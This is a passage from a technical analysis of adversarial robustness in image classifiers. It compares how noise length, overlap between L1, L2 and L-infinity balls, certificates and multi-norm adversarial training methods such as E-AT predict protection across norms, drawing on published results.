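Their experiments support it for deep networks too. For VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, they measured the radius at which noise from each norm changes the prediction 1.5 per cent of the time. A formula based on the distance to the boundary predicted these radii well, using a constant they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

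Another test by Franceschi and colleagues comes closer to isolating length. They added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of each image, scaled so that every image received the same total amount. The noise was therefore more concentrated in images with fewer white pixels. Their analysis predicts that the amount of noise needed to change the class should not depend on how concentrated it is, and should lie between 0.5√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary. Results for 30,000 images mostly matched this prediction, though some images with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit. That limit is four times the lower one, so the test would miss moderate differences between sparse and dense noise.

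These results concern noise added to a finished classifier, and Siedel and colleagues added it during training. For a linear model trained with squared error, the step from one to the other is short. Averaged over the noise, the training loss equals the loss on clean images plus a penalty:

penalty = (L2 norm of w)² × L² / d

The penalty again depends only on the noise's length, so training on L1, L2 or L-infinity noise of equal length would produce the same model. Deep networks are not linear and usually train with a different loss, so this gives a reason to expect similar results for them but doesn't prove it.

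### Does length fit the training results?

One simple explanation for the weak CIFAR-100 results of L-infinity training is that it used shorter noise. L-infinity noise of radius 0.04 has a length of about 1.3, roughly half that of the noise the other classifiers trained on. L1 noise of radius 100 and L2 noise of radius 2.5 both have lengths of about 2.5, and L0.5 noise of radius 150,000 has a length of about 2.4. The strongest CIFAR test noises with p of at least 1 all have lengths of about 5, so the other classifiers trained on noise closer in length to these tests.

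The results averaged over all three architectures are mixed. This table lists the changes in average noise error that Siedel and colleagues report and adds calculated lengths, which ignore the limits on pixel values.

| Dataset | Training noise | Length | Change in average noise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | L0.5, radius 75,000 | 1.2 | −10.6 points |
| CIFAR | L2, radius 1 | 1.0 | −11.9 points |
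| CIFAR | L-infinity, radius 0.02 | 0.64 | −10.9 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | L0.5, radius 1,200,000 | 2.4 | −4.4 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | L2, radius 2 | 2.0 | −3.0 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, radius 0.04 | 2.6 | −4.5 points |

On Tiny ImageNet, longer noise gave more protection. The L0.5 and L-infinity noises were almost equal in length and gave almost equal protection, although neither ball contains much of the other. On CIFAR, length alone does not explain the protection, because the L-infinity noise was about half as long as the L0.5 noise and gave slightly more protection.

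Two noises of equal length can protect equally well against random noise and still have different side effects. On Tiny ImageNet, the L-infinity noise raised clean error by 0.8 points, while the L0.5 noise lowered it by 0.1. On realistic corruptions other than pixel noise, such as blur, the L-infinity noise raised error by 2.2 points and the L0.5 noise by 0.5.

The L0 results contradict the length explanation most clearly. Setting 3 per cent of a CIFAR image's values to 0 or 1 affects about 92 of them. The noise then has a length of about 4.8 on a mid-grey image and 6.8 on a black one, roughly two to three times that of the L1 noise of radius 100. If only length mattered, L0 training should have given the most protection in the CIFAR-100 comparison, but it gave the least.

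A likely reason is that a network stops behaving linearly when single values change by half their range or more. It could learn to ignore isolated extreme values, which would help against L0 noise but not against small changes to every value. This explanation doesn't depend on shared volume, though shared volume also predicts the right result.

L0.5 training may also have succeeded because of how concentrated its noise is. In L0.5 noise, the 1 per cent of values that change most account for about 35 per cent of the squared length, compared with about 3 per cent in L-infinity noise. Training on L0.5 noise exposes a classifier to both large isolated changes and small widespread ones in the same image. This explanation is a conjecture, and a limited one, because L0.5 training still did not protect well against L0 noise.

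### Evidence from 2026

Two newer papers offer indirect evidence from Gaussian noise, which resembles L2 noise, and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values and resembles L0 noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects noise into a network, shaped by how the network's internal activations vary when its input images are corrupted. It finds limited transfer among corruptions that add noise or change brightness, with Gaussian and impulse noise the most compatible. This seems inconsistent with the earlier experiments, in which L0 was isolated from the other norms, but the results don't directly contradict each other because Siedel and colleagues add noise to the image itself rather than inside the network.

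In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding impulse noise to AugMix training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 62.4 to 61.6 per cent and on clean images from 17.8 to 17.5 per cent. The corrupted-image average includes corruptions other than noise, so it cannot show whether protection carries over from one norm to another. Neither paper matches its noises by length or by overlap.

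### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The two explanations' predictions differ most when two noises have equal length but their balls share almost no volume. On CIFAR images, L1 noise of radius 98 and L-infinity noise of radius 0.078 both have length 2.5, and these radii are well within the no-overlap range. One could train a classifier on each noise and test both classifiers on both noises. If length determines protection, all four error rates should be about equal. If shared volume determines it, each classifier should do clearly better on the noise it was trained on.

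L2 noise would be a poor choice for this test. An L2 ball of radius 2.5 contains about half of each of the other two balls, so either explanation could account for good transfer.

The reverse case is harder to construct, because it needs test noise that is longer than the training noise but still inside the training ball. Nearly all L0.5 noise of radius 190,000 lies inside the L1 ball of radius 98, but it is longer than noise drawn from that ball, with a length of about 3.1. If length predicts performance, a classifier trained on the L1 ball should do about as badly on this noise as on L1 noise of radius 120, which lies outside the ball. If shared volume predicts performance, the classifier should do about as well as on its training noise. A poor result would not be enough to show that length was the cause, since L0.5 noise is also more concentrated.

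Both comparisons need several noise lengths, because a network can overfit to the one noise strength it trained on. They also need separate errors for each test noise, since an average over nine norms would hide the differences between them.

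## Does overlap predict protection against attacks under another norm?

Overlap by volume poorly predicts protection against attacks under another norm, and can overestimate or underestimate it. On handwritten digits, an L-infinity ball can contain 98 per cent of an L2 ball, yet training against L-infinity attacks gives almost no protection against L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, training against one of these kinds of attack gives most of the protection that training against the other would, even though L-infinity and L2 balls of nearly equal volume barely overlap.

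### Where attacks land

Volume describes where random points fall, but an attacker picks the most damaging point. For a linear classifier with weights w, we can write down that point for each ball.

| Ball | Most damaging perturbation | Shift in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Change every value by the full radius | radius × L1 norm of w |
| L2 | Change each value in proportion to its weight | radius × L2 norm of w |
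| L1 | Put the whole radius into the value with the largest weight | radius × L-infinity norm of w |

Attacks on deep networks usually take many small steps guided by the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error changes with each input value. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the steepest step has the form shown in the table, with the gradient in place of the weights.

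The most damaging points lie at the corners of the L-infinity and L1 balls. A corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, while almost all random points in that ball have L2 norms close to 1.00.

Protection against attacks under another norm depends on the classifier as well as the balls. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to k of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and ignores the rest. An L-infinity attack of radius 8/255 shifts the classifier's weighted sum in proportion to 8k/255, and an L2 attack of radius 0.5 shifts it in proportion to 0.5√k. If k is at least 255, the L-infinity attack shifts the sum more, so a classifier that withstands it also withstands the L2 attack. If k is smaller, a classifier that withstands the L-infinity attack may not withstand the L2 attack. The L-infinity ball contains 21 per cent of the L2 ball whatever the value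 of k.

### How many attack examples lie in both balls?

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks with projected gradient descent, which steps along the gradient and moves the perturbation back into the ball whenever it leaves. They then counted how many of the resulting adversarial examples also satisfied the limit in another norm.

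Their L1, L2 and L-infinity radii were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing); 3, 0.2 and 4/255 on German traffic signs; and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column adds the calculated share of volume for CIFAR-10.

| Examples from | Inside the ball of | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Volume share, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
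| L1 attack | L-infinity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| L-infinity attack | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | practically 0% |
| L1 attack | L2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | practically 100% |
| L2 attack | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | practically 0% |
| L2 attack | L-infinity | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% | 96% |
| L-infinity attack | L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | practically 0% |

On CIFAR-10, whenever one ball contains practically none of another's volume, it also contains none of the other norm's attack examples. But a volume share close to 100 per cent is a poor predictor of how many attack examples the ball contains. For example, the L-infinity ball contains 98 per cent of the L1 ball's volume but none of the L1 attack examples.

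The L2 examples on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the exception, and the radii help explain why. On these datasets the L-infinity radius is a third of the L2 radius, so an L2 perturbation leaves the L-infinity ball only if a single value accounts for more than a ninth of the perturbation's squared length. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the threshold is only about 1/163.

Croce and Hein conclude that it is much harder to make a classifier robust in all the balls together than in one. But the count doesn't show that the shared region is free of adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent searches for the largest error and tends to use the whole radius, so it can miss smaller perturbations that also change the class. Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks on ordinary classifiers kept most of their success when no single value could change much, which also suggests that less concentrated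 examples exist.

A zero count doesn't rule out protection either. The same paper reports the error rates of small networks under attack, before and after adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations. These error rates are lower bounds, because a stronger attack could find more errors.

| Dataset | Error under L1 attack, before → after | Error under L2 attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
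| Fashion-MNIST | 31.3% → 19.0% | 65.8% → 17.1% |
| Traffic signs | 60.5% → 64.0% | 38.4% → 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.0% → 39.6% | 48.9% → 33.3% |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training cut the L1 error by about a third, although none of the L1 examples against the ordinary network lay in the L-infinity ball. L-infinity training also did slightly better than L2 training against both L1 and L2 attacks, where L2 training left errors of 41.9 and 35.3 per cent. On the traffic signs, where again none of the L1 examples lay in the L-infinity ball, L-infinity training made the L1 error slightly worse.

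### How training moves the attack examples

Changing the classifier also changes where attack examples lie. Araujo and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, using radii of 0.031 for L-infinity and 0.83 for L2 so that the balls had similar volumes.

| Attack | Classifier | Average L2 norm of the examples | Average L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.075 |
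| L2 | Trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.83 | 0.200 |
| L-infinity | Ordinary | 1.40 | 0.031 |
| L-infinity | Trained on L2 attacks | 1.64 | 0.031 |

Even against the ordinary classifier, the average L2 example's largest change was more than twice the L-infinity radius, and after L-infinity training it was more than six times the radius. The L-infinity examples also moved closer to the corners of their ball, where the L2 norm is 1.72. For a random point in that ball, even a norm of 1.40 would be about 60 standard deviations above the mean, measured by squared norm.

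Araujo and colleagues interpret the movement as attackers avoiding the region that training has secured, but the linear case suggests another cause. An L-infinity attack does damage in proportion to the L1 norm of the weights, so training against it favours a classifier that relies on fewer input values. The L2 attack changes each value in proportion to its weight, so its perturbations would also concentrate on fewer values, even if training had secured no particular region.

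They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the class. Against the ordinary classifier, most of the examples it found were inside both balls. After L-infinity training, most were outside the L-infinity ball but still inside the L2 ball. The caption of their chart gives the L-infinity radius as 0.3, which is probably a misprint for 0.03, since the other experiments use 0.031.

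From this shift they conclude that the L2 robustness of an L-infinity-trained classifier is "almost null". Their own accuracy figures don't support that:

| Training | Clean images | Under L-infinity attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| L2 attacks | 85% | 37% | 52% |

L-infinity training raised accuracy under L2 attack from 0 to 37 per cent, about seven-tenths of the accuracy that L2 training achieved. If attack examples were spread evenly, the paper's theorem on balls of equal volume would suggest no such protection. If the smallest L2 perturbations had stayed the same size, as stated in the chart's caption, accuracy at the L2 radius of 0.83 should have stayed near zero.

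The partial protection looks real. The accuracies come from an attack with only 20 steps, so a weak test could explain the conflict, but *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) also reports substantial protection under a stronger test, with 100 steps and 10 random starting points at the smaller L2 radius of 0.5. In that test, a network trained on L-infinity attacks classified 62.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for one trained on L2 attacks.

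### How much protection carries over

If volume predicted protection, training on one ball would work best against attacks from balls that lie mostly inside it. The next table compares the calculated share of volume with the measured accuracy. The last accuracy column shows the accuracy of a network trained under the same norm it was tested on.

| Data | Training ball | Tested ball | Share of tested ball inside training ball | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy if trained on the tested norm | Source |
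|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | practically 100% | 12.1% | 78.5% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | 98% | 11.3% | 71.8% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| MNIST | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | practically 100% | 68.0% | 78.5% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 7.84 | 0.1% | 16.4% | 66.2% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, 7.84 | L-infinity, 4/255 | practically 0% | 53.4% | 71.0% | Tramèr and Boneh |
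| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | L2, 0.83 | practically 0% | 37% | 52% | Araujo and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | L2, 0.5 | 16% | 62.3% | 67.3% | Patil and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 0.031 | practically 0% | 28.8% | 48.8% | Patil and colleagues |

Some rows fit the prediction, such as L2 training against L1 attacks on MNIST, but the two MNIST rows for L-infinity training clearly do not. The ordinary MNIST network scored 12.4 per cent under L1 attack and 8.5 per cent under L2 attack, so L-infinity training barely changed these scores despite the nearly complete overlap.

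Tramèr and Boneh traced this failure to filters that the network had learned in its first layer, which respond only when a pixel value exceeds about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so an L-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can't push them across either threshold. An L2 attack of radius 2 can raise 44 black pixels to just above 0.3. The attacks succeed in the roughly 2 per cent of the L2 ball's volume where at least one pixel changes by more than 0.3.

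The thresholds also make weaker attacks overstate the network's robustness. A black pixel has no effect on these filters until its value passes 0.3, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which pixels to change. Under projected gradient descent within the L2 ball, the L-infinity-trained network still classified 78.1 per cent of images correctly. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, cut this to 14.0 per cent. Someone who ran only projected gradient descent would have concluded that L-infinity training protects very well against L2 attacks, as the balls' volumes suggest.

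On CIFAR-10, training on L1 attacks protected against L-infinity attacks much better than the reverse. L1 training gave three-quarters of the accuracy under L-infinity attacks that L-infinity training gave, while in the other direction the share was only a quarter. Judging by the volume the balls share, we would expect little protection in either direction. The result for L1 training may not be general, because Patil and colleagues cite later work in which training on L1 attacks alone gave very low robustness to every attack.

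The volume of overlap also does not predict which norm a network is weakest against. With the L-infinity radius at 0.031, the L-infinity ball contains about a third of the L1 ball of radius 12 and a sixth of the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Yet Patil and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network scored 15.0 per cent under L1 attack and 62.3 per cent under L2 attack. Three other methods of L-infinity training gave similar results, with 13 to 20 per cent under L1 attack and 59 to 60 per cent under L2 attack.

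Their ImageNet results are similar but less decisive. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity attacks, using radii of 2/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 72 for L1. At these radii, the L-infinity ball contains about 99 per cent of the L1 ball and practically none of the L2 ball. The network's accuracy was 14.8 per cent under L1 attack, 19.9 per cent under L2 attack and 47.8 per cent under L-infinity attack. They had no networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks for comparison, so the L1 test may simply have been harder.

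### A data model where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can be robust to both L-infinity and L1 attacks. In their model, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d for a fixed positive number α, so each weak feature says very little about the label.

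A classifier can use either the strong feature or the weak ones. If it relies on the strong feature, small L-infinity perturbations can't fool it, but an L1 attacker can change that feature by the whole radius. If it adds up the weak features, an L1 attacker can move the total by at most the radius, which is small compared with the total's average size of α√d when d is large. An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by the radius, moving the total by d times the radius. With α = 2 and no attack, classifying by the sum of the weak features is 97.7 per cent accurate.

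The theorem states that when the L-infinity radius is 2η and the L1 radius is 2, every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof considers one attack on each class. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature of a +1 input down by 2η, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a −1 input. Either way, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The original label cannot be recovered from such an input, so any label the classifier assigns is right under one attack and wrong under the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100 per cent. Stronger attacks can only lower the total.

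In this model, a classifier can be robust to one of the L1 and L-infinity attacks only by sacrificing robustness to the other, even though the L1 threat model is redundant given the L-infinity one when judged by volume. For d = 3,072 and α = 2, the L-infinity radius is 0.072, and less than 10^-45 of the L1 ball's volume lies outside the L-infinity ball.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. All the information must be split between one feature that an L1 attacker can flip and many independent features that an L-infinity attacker can erase, and both radii must be large enough for these attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their model is much simpler than real data and describe other settings of the same model in which one classifier can resist both attacks.

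In their CIFAR-10 results, the L1-trained network classified 53.4 per cent of images correctly under L-infinity attack and 66.2 per cent under L1 attack. The sum, 119.6 per cent, also exceeds the theorem's limit, so the two kinds of robustness do not exclude each other on these images at those radii. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but not how severe it is for photographs.

### Perturbations in a common subspace

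Patil and colleagues offered a geometric reason why protection might carry over to attacks under another norm. They suggested that perturbations under different norms point in similar directions when the decision boundary is nearly flat and in different directions when it curves sharply. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on L-infinity perturbations using TRADES, a form of adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 image, they computed an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 perturbation. They then found the perpendicular directions along which the L2 perturbations varied most, ranked them, and measured how much of each kind of perturbation lay along each one.

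In the ordinary network, the L-infinity and L1 perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the TRADES network, all three kinds were concentrated in the first 250 directions, beyond which the average squared projection fell below a tenth of its maximum.

This supports the idea that adversarial training makes networks vulnerable in fewer directions, and that attacks under different norms exploit some of the same directions. But the measurement averages over images, and two perturbations of the same image can lie in the same 250 dimensions and still be perpendicular.

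Even with a flat decision boundary, perturbations under different norms point in different directions. For a linear classifier whose 3,072 weights follow a normal distribution, the L-infinity and L2 perturbations are about 37 degrees apart. An L1 perturbation that changes only the value with the largest weight is about 86 degrees from the L2 perturbation. This could help explain why L-infinity training protects much better against L2 attacks than against L1 attacks. In the accuracy tests, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scored 59.6 per cent under L2 attack but only 19.8 per cent under L1 attack.

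### Newer measurements

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, but L1 attacks remain a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms. Average robustness across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under L-infinity alone, and worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower. Of the four models it profiles in detail, those trained under L-infinity were consistently less robust to L1 attacks than to attacks under the other norms. The size of the drops depends on the radii, since a larger L1 radius would lower any model's measured robustness.

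Comparing models at a single radius can also be misleading. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 robust models under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives accuracy at every radius. One example compares a CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity attacks with one trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. One model is more accurate at the usual L2 radius of 0.5, but the order reverses at larger radii.

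Their results also suggest that standard tests slightly overstate protection under a norm that training did not use. They scored AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, by how close it came to the best result from all their attacks, with 100 per cent meaning that it matched that result. On CIFAR-10 under L2, AutoAttack averages 99.3 per cent for the four L2-trained models but 97.8 per cent for the twelve L-infinity-trained ones. On ImageNet, where all ten models used L-infinity training, the L2 average is 96.4 per cent. These gaps are too small to account for all the protection against L2 attacks found on CIFAR-10, but weaker attacks may account for part of it.

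The newer studies still leave a gap in the evidence on whether L-infinity training makes L1 training unnecessary. Judging this requires comparable models trained on each norm, but of the 30 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 22 used L-infinity training alone and only one used L1 training alone.

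## When does robustness in some balls bring robustness in another?

If part of ball A lies outside ball B, a robustness certificate for B does not by itself guarantee robustness in A, because the classifier could make an error in that part. Extending the guarantee to A requires knowing more about the classifier, such as that it is linear near the image.

### Converting one certificate into another

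An L2 certificate of radius r also certifies the L-infinity ball of radius r/√d, because the corners of that ball fit inside the L2 ball. At d = 3,072, √d is about 55.4. The table applies this rule and its counterparts for the other norms to the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

| Certificate | L1 radius it guarantees | L2 radius it guarantees | L-infinity radius it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 12 | 12 | 0.217 | 1.0/255 |
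| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

When converted to another norm, no certificate here reaches half the customary radius for that norm. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to guarantee an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

The loss is greater for larger images. For ImageNet images with d = 150,528, the divisor is 388, so an L2 certificate of radius 2 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 1.3/255. Covering the usual 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1. Image files usually store each value in steps of 1/255, so an L2 certificate with a radius below 1.52 converts to an L-infinity radius smaller than one step, which covers no altered image that such a file could store.

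These conversions assume the worst possible classifier. For a linear classifier that spreads its weight evenly over 255 values and ignores the rest, the divisor is only √255, so an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 gives an L∞ radius of almost exactly 8/255. A method that examines the classifier itself can therefore prove a much larger L∞ radius than a conversion.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves its results for L2 attacks, then uses these inequalities to extend them to L1 and L-infinity by changing only the radius. The radius can stay the same for L1, but may have to shrink by a factor of √d for L-infinity, which is large for images. The extension fails for L0 because an L0 limit does not restrict how far a single value can move.

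In images, the pixel range limits how much each value can change, so an L1 certificate of radius 12 covers any change to 12 values, while an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 does not cover changing even one value across its full range.

### What two certificates guarantee together

Suppose a classifier has certificates for an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball around the same image, and neither ball contains the other. The classifier's decision is then constant on the union of the two balls. How large an L2 ball fits inside that union?

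*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* answers this exactly for every p. Write ε₁ and ε∞ for the two radii. A perturbation outside both balls has an L1 norm above ε₁ and a largest change above ε∞. To find the smallest such perturbation in Lp:

1. Let M be the size of the largest change. It must be at least ε∞.
2. The other d − 1 changes must then add up to at least ε₁ − M. For a fixed total, the sum of their p-th powers is smallest when they are all equal.
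3. The p-th power of the Lp norm is therefore at least M^p + (ε₁ − M)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1).
4. This expression rises with M whenever M is above ε₁/d. Since neither ball contains the other, ε∞ is above ε₁/d, so the smallest value comes at M = ε∞.

The result is

radius inside the union = (ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p)

The formula is correct, but the published proof skips the fourth step. It assumes that the other changes always add up to at least ε₁ − ε∞, which is false when the largest change exceeds ε∞.

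For CIFAR-10, with an L1 radius of 12 and an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of 0.218. The L1 certificate alone guarantees 0.217, so adding the L-infinity certificate increases the guaranteed L2 radius by less than 1 per cent. The limiting perturbation changes one value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 1/255. It is just outside both balls, so a classifier could have both certificates and still misclassify an image perturbed this way.

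### Filling the gap between the balls

A linear classifier that is robust on two balls is also robust on their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of points from the two balls. This is because its decision boundary is flat, so if two points lie on the same side, every point on the line segment between them does too. The same holds for an affine classifier, which adds a constant to each weighted sum, and for more than two classes, because a flat boundary separates each pair of classes.

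The hull contains a much larger L2 ball than the union does. To see where its radius comes from, take a linear classifier with weights w, and call the change in its weighted sum needed to alter the decision its margin. Robustness to the L1 attack requires a margin above 12 times the largest weight. Robustness to the L-infinity attack requires a margin above 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying the two conditions gives

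margin² > 12 × (8/255) × (largest weight) × (sum of absolute weights)

The product of the last two factors is at least the sum of the squared weights, because no weight exceeds the largest one. The margin is therefore more than √(12 × 8/255) times the L2 norm of w, so an L2 attack needs a radius above 0.61 to overcome it.

The exact theorem, for any p between 1 and infinity, is

radius inside the hull = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

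Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2, the result is always close to √(ε₁ × ε∞). At the CIFAR-10 radii, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the result is 0.614. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* gives 0.6178 for the same formula and radii, a small error that doesn't affect its conclusions.

| Data and radii | L2 radius from the L1 certificate alone | L2 radius inside the union | L2 radius inside the hull | L2 radius tested |
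|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L1 12, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.614 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet: L1 255, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 2.00 | 2 |

The usual L2 ball for CIFAR-10 lies inside the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls, but almost four-fifths of its volume is outside both balls. The L2 threat model therefore covers many perturbations that the other two don't. It is still redundant for a linear classifier, because a linear classifier that is robust in both balls is also robust throughout their convex hull.

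The L2 radius inside the hull does not depend on the input dimension d, whereas the radius inside the union shrinks as images grow. The ratio of the hull's radius to the union's is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ = √d, where it is about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and Boneh considered an attacker who mixes two perturbations, using some fraction of the first radius and the remaining fraction of the second. For L1 and L-infinity balls, these mixtures fill exactly the convex hull of the two balls. They proved that mixing gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and found that their CIFAR-10 networks were about as robust to mixtures as to the separate attacks.

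They also proved that robustness on both balls does not always imply robustness on the hull. In some settings of their data model, a classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks, but only if it is non-linear, and no classifier can resist mixtures of the two.

### Certificates for networks that are linear in pieces

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is affine within each one, so the hull argument applies wherever a single region is large enough.

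Croce and Hein turned this into a certificate. For a given image, one pass through the network gives the flat boundaries of the image's region and the affine formula that holds inside it. The Lp distance from the image to a boundary is the absolute value of the boundary's linear expression at the image, divided by the Lq norm of its weights. The divisor is the largest absolute weight for L1 and the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity.

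Let ρ₁ be the L1 distance from the image to the nearest side of the region or decision boundary, whichever is closer, and let ρ∞ be the corresponding L-infinity distance. No side or decision boundary then cuts through the L1 ball of radius ρ₁ or the L-infinity ball of radius ρ∞. Both balls therefore lie on the same side of each boundary, and so does their hull. Putting ρ₁ and ρ∞ into the hull formula gives a certified radius for every p between 1 and infinity.

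A small region gives a weak certificate, so Croce and Hein designed a training method, MMR-Universal, to enlarge the regions. It adds a penalty when boundaries come closer to a training image than a target L1 or L-infinity distance, but the penalty has no L2 term.

They tested it on small convolutional networks, using the same radii as in their count of shared attack examples. Each L2 radius is slightly smaller than the one predicted by the hull. For CIFAR-10, the tested radius is 0.1 and the predicted one is 0.125. They certified the results by applying existing verification methods to each ball separately. The hull theorem motivated the training, but the reported certificates do not come from it.

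In the table, uncertified error is the percentage of images for which the verification methods could not rule out an error. For the union, an image counts as certified only if it is certified in all three norms.

| Dataset | Clean error | Error under attack, union | Uncertified error, union | Lowest uncertified error of other methods, union | Uncertified error, L2 | Lowest uncertified error of L2-trained networks, L2 |
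|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.6% | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 19.9% |
| Traffic signs | 16.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% |

MMR-Universal was the only method with useful certificates for the union on all four datasets. Its training included no L2 term, yet on the traffic signs its provable L2 robustness was within a percentage point of the best L2-trained network's. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was 17.5 points. For provable robustness, L2 training is therefore close to redundant on the traffic signs but clearly not on Fashion-MNIST.

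MMR-Universal's certificates come with more errors on clean images: on CIFAR-10 it misclassified 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Adversarial training on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks gave a lower error under attack than MMR-Universal, 57.1 per cent, but the verification methods could not certify the resulting network on a single image in all three norms. In their later paper, Croce and Hein describe MMR-Universal as working only for small networks and fairly small radii.

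### Training on L1 and L-infinity alone

In that later paper, Croce and Hein applied the same geometry to adversarial training of large networks. They reasoned that if the hull contains the L2 ball, training may not need L2 attacks. They called the method extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT).

For each batch of images, E-AT runs only one attack, either L1 or L-infinity, so it takes about as much computation as training for one norm. When training a network from scratch, choosing between the two at random works well. When fine-tuning a network that is already robust in one norm, E-AT picks each norm with probability proportional to the network's recent error under it. If the network misclassifies 60 per cent of images under L1 attack and 40 per cent under L-infinity attack, E-AT uses L1 attacks 60 per cent of the time.

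Earlier methods for several norms also use L2 attacks:

- **SAT** picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.
- **AVG** runs all three attacks and trains on all of the results.
- **MAX** runs all three and trains on the most damaging result for each image.
- **MSD** tries a step in each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one.

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 three times with each method. The table gives average accuracies at the usual radii. An image counts towards the union only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

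| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 153 |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | 195 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
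| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
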